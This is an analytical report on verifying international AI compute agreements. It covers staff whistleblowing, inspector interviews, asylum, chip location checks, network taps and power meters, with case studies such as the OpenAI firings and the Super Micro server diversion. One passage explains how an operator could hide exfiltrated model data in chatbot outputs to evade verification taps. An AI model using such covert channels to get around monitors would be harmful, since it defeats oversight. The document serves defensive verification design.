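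The best recent evidence on the third premise comes from OpenAI's dismissal of three members of its safety staff, which became public on October 1, 2026. OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator. He says OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, and gave no details (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

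The third employee, Jasmine Wang, says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company gave her this access for recruiting and never removed it, even though she asked it to. If she is right, OpenAI punished her for its own failure to apply least-privilege access.

The three fired OpenAI employees wrote in an open letter that current employees were afraid to speak. OpenAI denies that it fires people for raising concerns and says that all three broke its policies more than once, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Without the details, outsiders can't tell who is right. But the firings' effect on whether the remaining staff raise concerns depends on what those staff believe, and even a justified firing can frighten them if the company does not explain it.

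The premises mostly concern surveillance, and other safeguards can affect reporting differently. The table gives their likely effects, which nobody seems to have measured.

| Safeguard | Likely effect on reporting |
|---|---|
| Vetting | Weakens it if the company selects for loyalty |
| Least-privilege access | Weakens it, because fewer people see the evidence |
| Two-person approval | Strengthens it, because a violator needs a second person's cooperation |
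| Logs that staff cannot edit | Could do either, because they preserve evidence of a violation but also show who looked at it |
| Rotation | Strengthens it, because more people learn about each workload |

Rotating staff could considerably increase the chance of a leak. If five people run a secret job and each has a 1% chance per year of exposing it, the chance of a leak within two years is about 10%. If five new people replace them every six months, and those who leave can still expose the job, the chance rises to 22%. A violator would therefore want to exempt its secret project from rotation, and an auditor could look for such exemptions.

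### Protecting secrets without watching everyone

Companies can avoid part of the conflict by controlling the data instead of the people. Thiergart and colleagues propose a physical limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold a model's weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, so copying it out at 10 gigabytes a day would take 100 days. The limit would not stop a technician from reporting a suspicious run, because a page of text describing the run is about 200 million times smaller than the model and the technician can remember what it says.

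Research ideas are much harder to protect this way. According to a RAND report, the know-how behind AI progress is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise. To protect it, a company has to monitor communication, which staff also use to raise concerns. The conflict between protecting secrets and letting staff raise concerns is therefore sharpest for researchers. It is milder for technicians, whose most useful reports concern data halls, dates and chip counts.

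Another option is to take the security logs out of management's control. A custodian who reports to the board or to an outside auditor could hold them, and a search for a named person could require a written reason and a second approval. The custodian would record every search, so that a regulator could later find out whether a manager had been looking for a whistleblower.

This would stop an angry manager from searching the logs alone, but a determined company could describe almost any disclosure as theft. The custodian might not know that the information had gone to a public authority. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues could also work against staff who raise concerns, because it calls for security, legal and human resources staff to work together on insider threats. The government guidance it reproduces lists a pattern of disgruntled behavior as a possible warning sign. An engineer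 who complains repeatedly about an unlawful run could easily fit that description.

A written exemption for whistleblowers would help if staff could trust it. Executive Order 13587, which created the modern insider threat programs of US agencies, bars those programs from trying to deter or detect lawful whistleblowing (reproduced in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents*, 2011). AI companies could adopt the same rule, but employees could not easily check that their company was following it.

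Separation is more credible where several companies share a site. If Oracle keeps the access records of its own technicians, OpenAI can't search them to find out who reported an OpenAI job. That doesn't protect a technician who reports Oracle, and in a state project the government could demand the records from both companies.

Staff therefore also need a channel that their employer cannot monitor. For an ordinary technician, a call to a regulator from a personal phone at home may be enough, if the report contains nothing copied from work systems. It would not be enough for someone under state surveillance. Baker and colleagues point out that encrypted connections do not protect people if a camera can see them typing or someone has tampered with their computer. They consider it safer for staff to visit a building that the outside verifier has secured.

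A thief could misuse an unmonitored channel too. Baker and colleagues suggest letting each person disclose only a very small amount of information, which would prevent anyone from passing on weights or large amounts of code, but not a short, valuable secret. The visits would also have to be routine for many employees, because a single engineer who asked to go would immediately attract suspicion.

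## Interviews and protected reporting under international agreements

If a government secretly orders a training run that breaks an agreement with a rival state to limit AI training, whistleblower law is of little use to the datacenter's staff. The same government controls the courts, the police and the border, so they can't safely phone a foreign inspector.

Baker and colleagues have the most detailed plan for reaching datacenter and infrastructure staff. No state has tried it for AI, so the evidence on whether it would work comes mostly from inspections of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs.

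### Three ways to learn from staff

Baker and colleagues distinguish whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence work. A whistleblower reveals a violation deliberately, while an employee who wants to keep it secret may reveal it by mistake in an interview, for example when two engineers give different accounts of what a datacenter hall was running in April. Interviews can therefore catch loyal accomplices, whom a whistleblower program would miss. But accomplices can rehearse their answers, and a simple false story, such as that the hall was running inference, is easy to remember.

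Intelligence agencies recruit informants, intercept messages and break into computers without the employer's consent, so a violator can't stop them by withdrawing its cooperation. Many countries have no agency capable of this. Baker and colleagues suggest that these countries could rely on the United States and China to watch each other, since each has good reason to expose the other.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), an earlier overview, classifies whistleblowers as a method a state can use without the other side's permission. It also acknowledges that a determined government might physically or digitally block staff from contacting inspectors. It proposes regular in-person interviews as a remedy, an idea it credits to Baker. These interviews need the permission of the government under inspection, so a whistleblower program strong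 enough to work against a hostile state depends partly on that state's consent.

### A visit to the inspectors

The plan by Baker and colleagues relies on the routine visits mentioned earlier, in which the employer sends relevant staff to a nearby building that the inspecting side has secured. Suppose a site has declared hall 6 idle from March to May, and one of its facility technicians goes to the building with the rest of her shift.

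Everyone stays in the interview for the same length of time, say 30 minutes, so that no one timing the interviews can pick out the people who had a lot to report.

The technician first reads the declarations about her own work, including the entry for hall 6. The employer has put them on an ordinary personal computer. A representative of each side supervises her, but neither can see the screen or keyboard. The employer's representative makes sure nobody misuses the files, and the inspectors' representative makes sure she reviews them. Her employer can't intimidate her as easily if it can't see what she is reading.

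The inspectors also take a cryptographic hash of the files, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. They compare it with the hash of the declarations they received earlier. Without this check, a violator could show its staff an accurate list and give the inspectors a false one. The inspectors can compare the hashes without reading the employer's confidential files.

The technician then speaks to an inspector in private. Both governments have agreed which violations she may report and what the inspector may ask. She can describe what she saw in hall 6, but she can't hand over code, data or model weights. If the inspector presses her for trade secrets, she can tell her employer afterwards. This safeguard may persuade a state to accept the visits, but it also gives the employer an excuse to question staff about their interviews.

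Suppose she reports that hall 6 ran at full power all spring. Baker and colleagues recommend that inspectors respond to inconclusive evidence by first asking for an explanation, then investigating the site more closely, and in an extreme case demanding that the state turn off some or all of its clusters. But if inspectors arrive at hall 6 on Wednesday, the state will look at who visited them on Tuesday. They could protect her better by waiting until staff from several more shifts have visited them, or by including hall 6 in a set of randomly chosen inspections, though a 90-day training run might finish in the meantime.

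A technician who reports a violation could receive a reward, but only after inspectors had independently confirmed her report. This condition discourages people from inventing violations for money, but it also means that an honest technician gets nothing if her employer destroys the evidence before inspectors find it. Someone under surveillance would have trouble explaining sudden wealth, so the payment might have to wait until she had left the country.

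### Impostors, accomplices and large workforces

The employer decides whom to send to interviews, so it could leave out the people who know about the violation or send impostors in their place, though each impostor would be another person who could report the deception. Baker and colleagues suggest checking people's publications and social media, testing whether they know what their job requires, and comparing the number of staff presented for each role with the usual number. Publications would rarely help confirm that someone is an electrician, but an inspector could ask them to explain how to isolate a faulty circuit.

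Loyal accomplices are a harder problem. Baker and colleagues propose staff training, public statements by leaders that reporting is legitimate, and changes to hiring. They concede that a state might still divide the work so finely and choose people so loyal that every accomplice would lie. A government breaking the agreement also has little reason to sincerely encourage reporting.

Interviewing all the staff of a large company can be expensive. Baker and colleagues note that TSMC, which manufactures most advanced AI chips, and Amazon's cloud division each have around 100,000 employees. Interviewing every employee for half an hour four times a year would take 200,000 hours at each company. If each interviewer can do 1,000 hours of interviews a year, each company would need 200 interviewers, who would cost $40 million a year at an assumed $200,000 each. A major power could afford this, but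 each company would also lose at least 200,000 hours of work a year. For a single site with 550 staff, the interviews would take only 1,100 hours a year.

Visiting only a random sample of staff would save money but lose most of the benefit. Suppose 30 of the 550 staff know about a violation, and each has a 5% chance of revealing it during a visit, deliberately or by mistake. The table gives the chance that one round of visits exposes the violation.

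| People who know | Inspectors see all 550 | Inspectors see 50 at random |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 79% | 13% |
| 5 | 23% | 2% |

The 5% is a guess, and like the earlier leak model, the calculation assumes that people decide independently. Further rounds would probably add less than the first, because someone who has kept quiet once is likely to do so again. A better way to save money is to interview everyone who schedules jobs or keeps them running, plus a sample of the rest. If 60 people do this work and they include all 30 who know, inspectors could reach the full 79% with about a ninth of the interviews.

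A larger gap in the visits is that a state will not send the staff of a datacenter it has hidden. Inspectors could reach those people only through companies they already know about, such as construction firms, maintenance contractors and chip distributors. For example, an electrician who had worked on a secret site for six months could report it when his regular employer sent him for a visit. Baker and colleagues think anonymous internet tools such as Tor might be enough for people the state is not watching closely.

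### Why not build a better lie detector

Interviews would be far more useful if inspectors could tell who was lying, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend research on better lie detection because it could be abused. A government could use a reliable lie detector to find dissidents, for example. It could also use one when asking every technician who came back from the inspectors' building whether she had reported anything, so the private screen and equal visit lengths would no longer protect anyone.

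Existing lie detectors are not reliable enough to settle whether staff are telling the truth. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), the CIA and NSA require polygraph examinations for all their personnel, although scientists have not established that these tests are reliable for screening. If a test caught 80% of liars and wrongly flagged 10% of honest people, then among 550 staff, 30 of them liars, it would flag 24 liars and 52 honest people. About two-thirds of the people inspectors suspected would be honest. A government using the same test to look for whistleblowers might accept that error rate.

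### Asylum

The visits help staff to report safely, but a state may still work out who spoke, in which case asylum gives that person somewhere to go. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have member states offer whistleblowers and their families protection, travel documents and help with secure transit. Including families is important because a government can punish relatives who stay behind.

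Scher and colleagues cite two American precedents. A 1949 law lets the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to weapons scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states. Both were for people with valuable expertise or intelligence. A technician who knows only that one datacenter hall was busy has much less to offer, so an AI agreement would have to promise asylum to people simply for reporting. Scher and colleagues think this might require an addition to the 1951 Refugee Convention, which protects people with a well-founded fear of persecution.

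Leaving also exposes the technician to the state as the source of the report. If she and her family disappear after a visit, her employer can guess what she said and start deleting records. Inspectors would need to be ready to act by the time she crossed the border.

A defection can lead to disclosures that years of inspections do not. Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programs, fled to Jordan in August 1995. Iraq then gave inspectors a huge number of documents and admitted that it had begun a crash program to build a nuclear weapon. But Kamel returned to Iraq in February 1996 after the government promised him a pardon, and gunmen killed him within days. He was also Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and knew far more than any technician would.

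### When inspectors have talked to staff

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, already talk to staff. Under a 1997 model agreement, they may interview a site's operators while looking for undeclared material, according to Scher and colleagues. Neither the nuclear nonproliferation treaty nor the IAEA's inspection rules protect an informant from their own government. The Chemical Weapons Convention also gives inspectors a right to interview staff, but representatives of the inspected state must be present, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. With those representatives in the room, an engineer could explain how a plant works but would be unlikely to accuse the government.

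Iraq was the most serious test of private interviews. In November 2002, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA and a second team of UN inspectors the right to interview anyone they chose, inside or outside Iraq, without an official present, and to take interviewees' families abroad. On March 7, 2003, Hans Blix, the head of the second team, told the council that his inspectors had asked 38 people for private interviews and only 10 had accepted on the inspectors' terms. Others wanted a witness or a tape recorder. The war began less than two weeks later, before any interviews took place abroad.

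American-led search teams later found no stockpiles of banned weapons, so the refusals had not been good evidence that Iraq was hiding any. The scientists may have been afraid of their own government, or of how inspectors would use their words. An AI inspector could easily mistake a frightened engineer's silence for proof of a secret run.

The legal right to privacy also gave scientists little protection because the government could see whether each one accepted a private interview. Routine visits would avoid this problem, since an employee does nothing unusual by going and is free to stay silent once there.

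A state may have reasons besides guilt to keep its experts away from inspectors. For years, Iran refused to let the IAEA interview Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom the agency suspected of having led work on nuclear weapons. Iranian officials accused the IAEA of exposing the country's scientists to assassins, and in 2020 attackers killed Fakhrizadeh near Tehran. An AI agreement would similarly give a rival the names of a country's best engineers. Governments might be more willing to let inspectors interview technicians, who are much easier to replace.

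Inspectors can also learn from questioning technicians. In 1991, British and American experts visited Vector, a research center in the secret Soviet biological weapons program. Its managers were evasive, but a junior laboratory worker told the British scientist David Kelly that the center was working with smallpox. This is encouraging for AI inspections. However, the worker knew which virus was in the laboratory, and few datacenter technicians know as much about a model.

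Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than on its own. In the early 1990s, it demanded a special inspection in North Korea because of intelligence about undeclared plutonium. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the nonproliferation treaty. Even if a datacenter technician's report were accurate, a country could similarly refuse an inspection.

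### What the draft treaty would give staff

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would protect more people than any of the laws now in force for AI. Its Article X covers employees, contractors and suppliers, as well as relatives and close associates who are at risk because of a report. People could anonymously report concealed chips, undeclared datacenters, forbidden training and false declarations. Confidentiality agreements could not prevent such reports, and a state that mistreated a whistleblower would violate the treaty.

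Article IX, which concerns research, would let the United States and China interview researchers who have worked in restricted areas or now work in related ones, but it does not mention datacenter staff. The researcher's home state could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. If that state ran the suspected project, the suspected violator would then be present at the interview, as under the chemical weapons rules.

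Infrastructure staff would meet inspectors mainly under Article VII, which covers datacenter monitoring. States would have to accept continuous checks at every declared cluster larger than 16 H100s. These could include on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, readings of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared workloads. If the available methods could not rule out forbidden training, the chips would have to stay off. Inspectors on site every day would get to know the technicians, but other people would see any conversation between them. More sensitive facilities could limit foreign inspectors' access, and a state might well choose one of those for a secret training run.

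Two other provisions could seriously weaken the protection for whistleblowers. The treaty's technical body would receive their reports, and it would have to give all its information, unfiltered, to the United States and China. A report about a Chinese datacenter would therefore reach the Chinese government. The draft requires the body to protect a whistleblower's identity, but the details of a report can be enough to identify its author. It would be safer if officials from third countries held such reports and passed on only the location that needs an inspection. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest hiring citizens of third countries as interviewers.

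Acting on a report would also be difficult. Inspecting a suspected site would need the consent of every member of the treaty's executive council, which would initially be just the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own sites. Scher and colleagues modeled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under the convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it. Even with this easier rule, no country asked for such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

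If the council agreed, the state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. During that time, other countries could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. A day is long enough to stop a training run and delete its records, but probably too short to remove 4,000 chips without anyone noticing. The draft treaty would therefore be more useful to a technician who had found undeclared chips than to one who had found an undeclared workload on declared chips.

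### How soon states could start

A whistleblower program mainly needs a building, trained interviewers and an agreed list of questions. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) rate whistleblower programs and interviews as highly feasible within a year. They expect these methods to be critical if states need to verify an agreement soon, since many technical methods would take years to develop. They also want asylum guarantees, neutral places for interviews, and reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance.

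This rating concerns how quickly states could set up the programs, not how well the programs would work. Baker and colleagues consider their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. The estimate of a year assumes that governments want an agreement and will let foreign inspectors speak to their staff.

The United States and China had not reached that point by the autumn of 2026. Their presidents' September summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). The two governments set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. The passages on AI in their official statements, reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), do not provide for inspections, interviews or whistleblower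 protection.

The November meeting in Shenzhen apparently added nothing of this kind. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how this would work. President Trump also rejected global regulation of AI that week, while President Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The planned incident channel would connect the two governments, so a technician could not use it to report either one.

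## Combining human checks with hardware mechanisms

When staff can't safely report a government or an employer, instruments attached to the machines, such as power meters, could supply some of the evidence. But an operator can tamper with these instruments, and people still have to install them, repair them and interpret unusual readings. Baker and colleagues therefore propose three technical layers of verification alongside whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence work. They call the six layers "largely independent" and expect each, once fully developed, to be able to verify an agreement without the others.

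### How the hardware would produce evidence

Some evidence could come from the AI chips. A chip with secure boot runs only approved versions of its basic software, and a private key stored inside lets it sign messages that nobody can forge. The chip could use this key to sign a certificate for each job, recording which code and data produced a model. An inspector with a complete set of certificates could tell a chatbot service from a training run without reading the customer's data. In a stricter design, called compliance locking, the chip would not run a forbidden job, or would slow down unless it regularly received permission to continue.

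Certificates would be the most precise evidence but also the hardest to trust. Baker and colleagues recount that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. In 2024, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related features. Engineers usually can't fix a hardware flaw in a finished chip, so a serious one might mean replacing millions of chips. A state would also have to believe that its rival's chip designers had not built in a way around the checks.

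A network tap copies the traffic on a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps on every link between a cluster and the outside world. Each tap calculates a hash of the passing data and sends only the hash to the inspector, while the operator stores the data. Weeks later, the inspector can choose a period at random and demand the original traffic. If the operator can't produce data that match the hash, it fails the check. If it can, computers in an isolated room inside the datacenter repeat the declared work to see whether it would have produced that traffic.

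Neither side has to trust the other's electronics in this arrangement. A simple glass splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the tap sends out, so the operator can confirm that only hashes are leaving.

Taps at the edge of a cluster mainly catch the results of secret work as they leave, so a forbidden training run could finish inside before anyone noticed. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a later and broader design for the research institute MIRI, Naci Cankaya writes that inspectors monitoring training would need either a tapped perimeter around the whole cluster or extra taps on the much faster network between the chips. The extra taps would probably have to record random samples, because the chips exchange so much data.

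External sensors, such as power meters, can reveal computing beyond the declared total, but their readings don't show that the declared jobs were real. Baker and colleagues would therefore combine the sensors with a small, secured cluster that repeats random pieces of the declared training. If an operator says that certain data and code turned Tuesday's saved version of a model into Wednesday's, the secured cluster should get Wednesday's version when it starts from Tuesday's and uses the same data and code. A violator might invent data designed to pass this test, and detecting such data is an open research problem.

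### What is ready in December 2026

Nobody appears to have demonstrated a complete network tap of this kind. Cankaya and colleagues tested a simulation that handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a datacenter carries 100 gigabits, about 2,600 times as much. Speed is probably not the main obstacle, since other researchers have used adapted network switches to remove hidden signals from traffic at 100 gigabits a second. Stock exchanges and military networks also use many of the necessary parts. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

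The cost of solving the remaining problems is harder to estimate. An AI chip can give slightly different results when it repeats a calculation, because it may add the numbers in a different order, which affects the rounding. If inspectors tolerate these differences, an operator can use them to hide messages. In the worst case that Cankaya and colleagues considered, an operator with 200,000 GPUs could smuggle out about 40 megabits a second in a chatbot's answers, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Making the calculations exactly repeatable would prevent this, and some developers have begun to do so.

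The MIRI design, a working draft from 2026, is meant to use existing parts and take weeks or months to install. Cankaya wants it to cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1% ($10 million for a $1 billion cluster). But he lists basic questions as unresolved, such as how to install the taps securely, how to power them, and how a tap could raise an alarm that a hostile state couldn't block.

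Chip location checks are much closer to use. In the version that has attracted most interest, a trusted server sends a signal to a chip and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts an upper limit on the distance:

200,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

A chip that responds quickly enough to a server in Singapore can't be in China. A slow response is much weaker evidence of the chip's location, because network congestion can also cause delays.

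In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology discusses his team's comparison of five kinds of location check, including video inspections and satellite positioning. The team found that only physical inspections and timed signals were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals. The team still recommends inspections as a supplement, especially for following up a suspicious result.

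The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require a way to check whether exported chips have gone to a forbidden destination. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him privately, though not in writing, that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia already offers customers a monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, that could indicate which country a chip is in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

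The act is one of three chip-security bills that senators are considering adding to the annual defense bill. On December 3, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed including a group of measures on chip sales to China in the defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). If the act passes in the version that a House committee approved in March, the Commerce Department would still have up to a year to impose the requirement.

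A chip's location is also weak evidence about training. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Staff would need customer or job records to tell the difference.

### Dummy servers at Super Micro's customer

A prosecution in New York shows why inspectors can't rely on counting boxes. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men, including Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to divert servers containing advanced Nvidia chips to China. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, claiming to be their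 final user. It then allegedly had servers repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China, including at least $510 million worth within a few weeks in spring 2025.

The defendants allegedly showed auditors thousands of non-working copies of the servers. The manufacturer's auditors visited a rented warehouse in August 2025. Before a later inspection by the Commerce Department, surveillance cameras recorded two men preparing some of the same copies by using a hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers.

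One of the three defendants, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The indictment describes Sun, a contractor, as a "fixer" and accuses him of lying to a Commerce Department officer during the December 2025 inspection. Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro.

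An inspector who counted these boxes and read the labels could have found everything in order. A hardware identity check would instead test the chips. The inspector connects a laptop to a server and sends a random number for the chip to sign with its private key. The signature should match the manufacturer's record for that chip, and a dummy can't produce a matching signature.

The inspector can test a random sample of servers instead of every machine. The formula for leaks also gives the chance of finding at least one fake, where *p* is the share of fake servers and the exponent is the number of tests. If one server in ten is fake, 30 tests give a 1 − 0.9<sup>30</sup> ≈ 96% chance of finding one. Prosecutors allege that the real servers from the purchases on display had all gone to China. If so, a single test would probably have been enough.

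But a person has to choose the machine and attach the cable. If the warehouse's staff chose the machine, they would offer a real server. If the test ran over the internet, a chip in China could sign the number. The manufacturer's records also have to be accurate. In August 2026, Taiwan indicted nine people for allegedly helping to forge documents that concealed illegal server exports. They include a senior Nvidia manager and two Supermicro employees, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026).

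The Chip Security Act might not prevent a similar deception. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the committee's version would let the Commerce Department satisfy the requirement with "periodic" on-site audits, which need not be random or at short notice. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound, because people who know when an inspector is coming can arrange the warehouse beforehand.

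### Work that hardware leaves to people

All the technical layers depend on somebody controlling the building. A technician could bypass a network tap by running a second cable around it, and a power meter misses whatever a hidden generator supplies. Cankaya and colleagues assume that someone is physically monitoring the site but don't try to solve that problem, which they compare to an insider threat. Their design also can't help find undeclared datacenters, so inspectors would still depend on construction workers, suppliers and satellite images.

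Cankaya proposes that guards or sensors continuously monitor the perimeter and the taps' cables, and track who enters and which devices they touch. Inspectors would occasionally examine random samples of the seals, sensors and optical parts, and check who made each device. An optical splitter is simple enough to inspect with a microscope, but no such inspection of a digital chip would satisfy a rival state, so each side would rely only on chips it had made itself.

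Repairs are the most frequent opportunity to cheat. During the training of Llama 3, Meta's hardware failed about once per 50,000 GPU-hours. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 failures a day at that rate. Some of these repairs would require a technician to open a cabinet and break its seal. If nobody records which part failed, which part replaced it and who applied the new seal, a violator could hide tampering among dozens of legitimate repairs.

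Ordinary technicians could do the work, since replacing a seal or reading a serial number takes little training. It is harder to decide who should employ them, because the operator's own technicians know the machines best but answer to the party being inspected, while foreign inspectors might steal secrets. Cankaya suggests including people from different backgrounds on inspection teams and having them watch one another.

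### What hardware adds to a person's report

A technician who reports that a hall ran at full power all spring is only one witness, and her employer can say she is mistaken or resentful. If a sealed meter has been sending its readings to an inspector since March, the inspector can check her account against them. Stored hashes of an operator's records would also make it hard for the operator to rewrite them after learning of her report.

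The hardware can also protect a staff member who reports a discrepancy. If the meter shows the same discrepancy, inspectors can cite the reading as their reason for coming and never mention her.

The inspectors can in turn use her report to decide where to look. If a secret job accounts for 0.1% of a cluster's records, they would need about 3,000 random checks for a 95% chance of finding it, by the formula used for the dummy servers. If she tells them which hall and which week, and the job accounts for 5% of those records, they would need only about 60. Cankaya expects a working system to screen millions of jobs a day, so a tip like this could save a lot of work.

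Hardware mechanisms also work at night, at remote sites and in halls where everyone is loyal to the violator. Companies sometimes used to have employees follow a batch of chips from the factory to its destination and account for every sealed crate. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes this method as expensive and open to abuse. As AI takes over engineering work, automatic records will have to replace more of what staff could once have reported.

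### One alert from start to finish

Suppose a datacenter covered by the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has 8,000 H100s in one hall. The operator has declared that half run a chatbot and half are idle. A busy chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, and suppose an idle one draws 0.3. At 2 a.m. on Monday, a sealed meter shows 11.2 megawatts.

Expected: (4,000 × 1.4 kW) + (4,000 × 0.3 kW) = 6.8 MW

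Unexplained: 11.2 − 6.8 = 4.4 MW

Switching a chip from idle to busy adds 1.1 kilowatts, so the extra power is equivalent to switching on 4,000 idle chips. At 40% utilization, those chips could pass the treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about a week, so the investigation has to be quick.

The alert may never occur, because a violator could bypass the meter or declare the 4,000 chips as part of the chatbot service so that the power use matched the declaration. In the second case, staff would need job records or other telemetry to expose the lie.

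After an alert, a technician on the night shift first checks for a fault. She compares the hall's meter with the one on the main switchboard and looks at the cooling system, because 4.4 megawatts of extra electricity should produce 4.4 megawatts of extra heat. If the cooling load has not changed, the meter is probably wrong. At Meta's failure rate, a hall of this size would have about four hardware failures a day, so she may assume this is another one and close the alert. An accomplice could close it on purpose and write "faulty sensor" in the log.

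A second person with a different employer, such as a security contractor with electrical training, should then confirm the result by taking the readings again before seeing the technician's conclusion. The most likely failure is that the second person reads the technician's note and signs it without repeating the readings. Both may also depend on the same site manager, who can tell them that the idle chips are undergoing routine tests.

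The operator next informs an outside body, such as a regulator or the treaty's inspectors. If it reports promptly, suspicion falls mainly on the tenant, whereas if it stays silent, it starts to look like an accomplice. Baker and colleagues suggest using such reporting duties to work out who is to blame. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would likewise require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorized use, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. But the operator might delay its report for three days, saying it is investigating, while the tenant deletes its files, or the outside body might have nobody on duty who understands the report.

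Finally, an authorized group decides how to respond, from demanding an explanation to pausing the hall or imposing a partial penalty. The training run may end before the group is certain, but stopping an honest customer would idle 8,000 chips at a cost of about $384,000 a day, assuming $2 per chip-hour. The order may also not take effect, as when OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September 2026.

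If each of the five steps works 90% of the time, the sequence works only 0.9<sup>5</sup> ≈ 59% of the time. It would be better for the meter to alert the outside body at the same time as the technician, and for the site to have 24 hours to explain the reading. The technician and the second person could then no longer suppress the alert by staying silent. If the outside body also tests the site's explanation, only three steps have to work, and the sequence works 0.9<sup>3</sup> ≈ 73% of the time.

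The outside body would receive many more false alarms under this system. Cankaya warns that an agreement could collapse if states treated every technical fault as cheating, and cites the mistaken claims about Iraq's weapons. But if states always accept "malfunction" as an excuse, the system deters nobody. He proposes testing the equipment in advance to learn which faults are common, and agreeing on a series of increasingly intrusive checks that must end in a finding of either error or malice.

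### When the same accomplices defeat two layers

The argument for combining layers is easiest to see in numbers. Suppose that staff reports miss 40% of violations and hardware misses 30%. Nobody has measured these rates for AI datacenters, so the figures are only illustrative. If the two layers fail independently, both miss:

0.40 × 0.30 = 12%

If hardware and staff reports miss violations independently of each other, combining two mediocre checks would make a fairly good one. But suppose the hardware misses 30% of violations, all because accomplices on the site's staff disable the meters and keep quiet. Staff reports would miss those same violations, so the combination would also miss 30%.

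The truth is probably somewhere between these figures. Let *c* be the share of all violations in which the same accomplices defeat both layers, and assume that the layers fail independently in the rest. The share that both miss is:

*c* + (0.40 − *c*)(0.30 − *c*) ÷ (1 − *c*)

| Violations in which the same accomplices defeat both layers | Violations that both layers miss |
|---|---|
| 0% | 12% |
| 10% | 17% |
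| 20% | 22.5% |
| 30% | 30% |

In the alleged fraud with the dummy servers, the checks were less independent than they seemed. The manufacturer and the Commerce Department were separate organizations, but both sent people to look at servers in a warehouse, so the same dummies could be used for both visits. One of the accused was also a senior executive and board member of the manufacturer, whose compliance team carried out the first audit.

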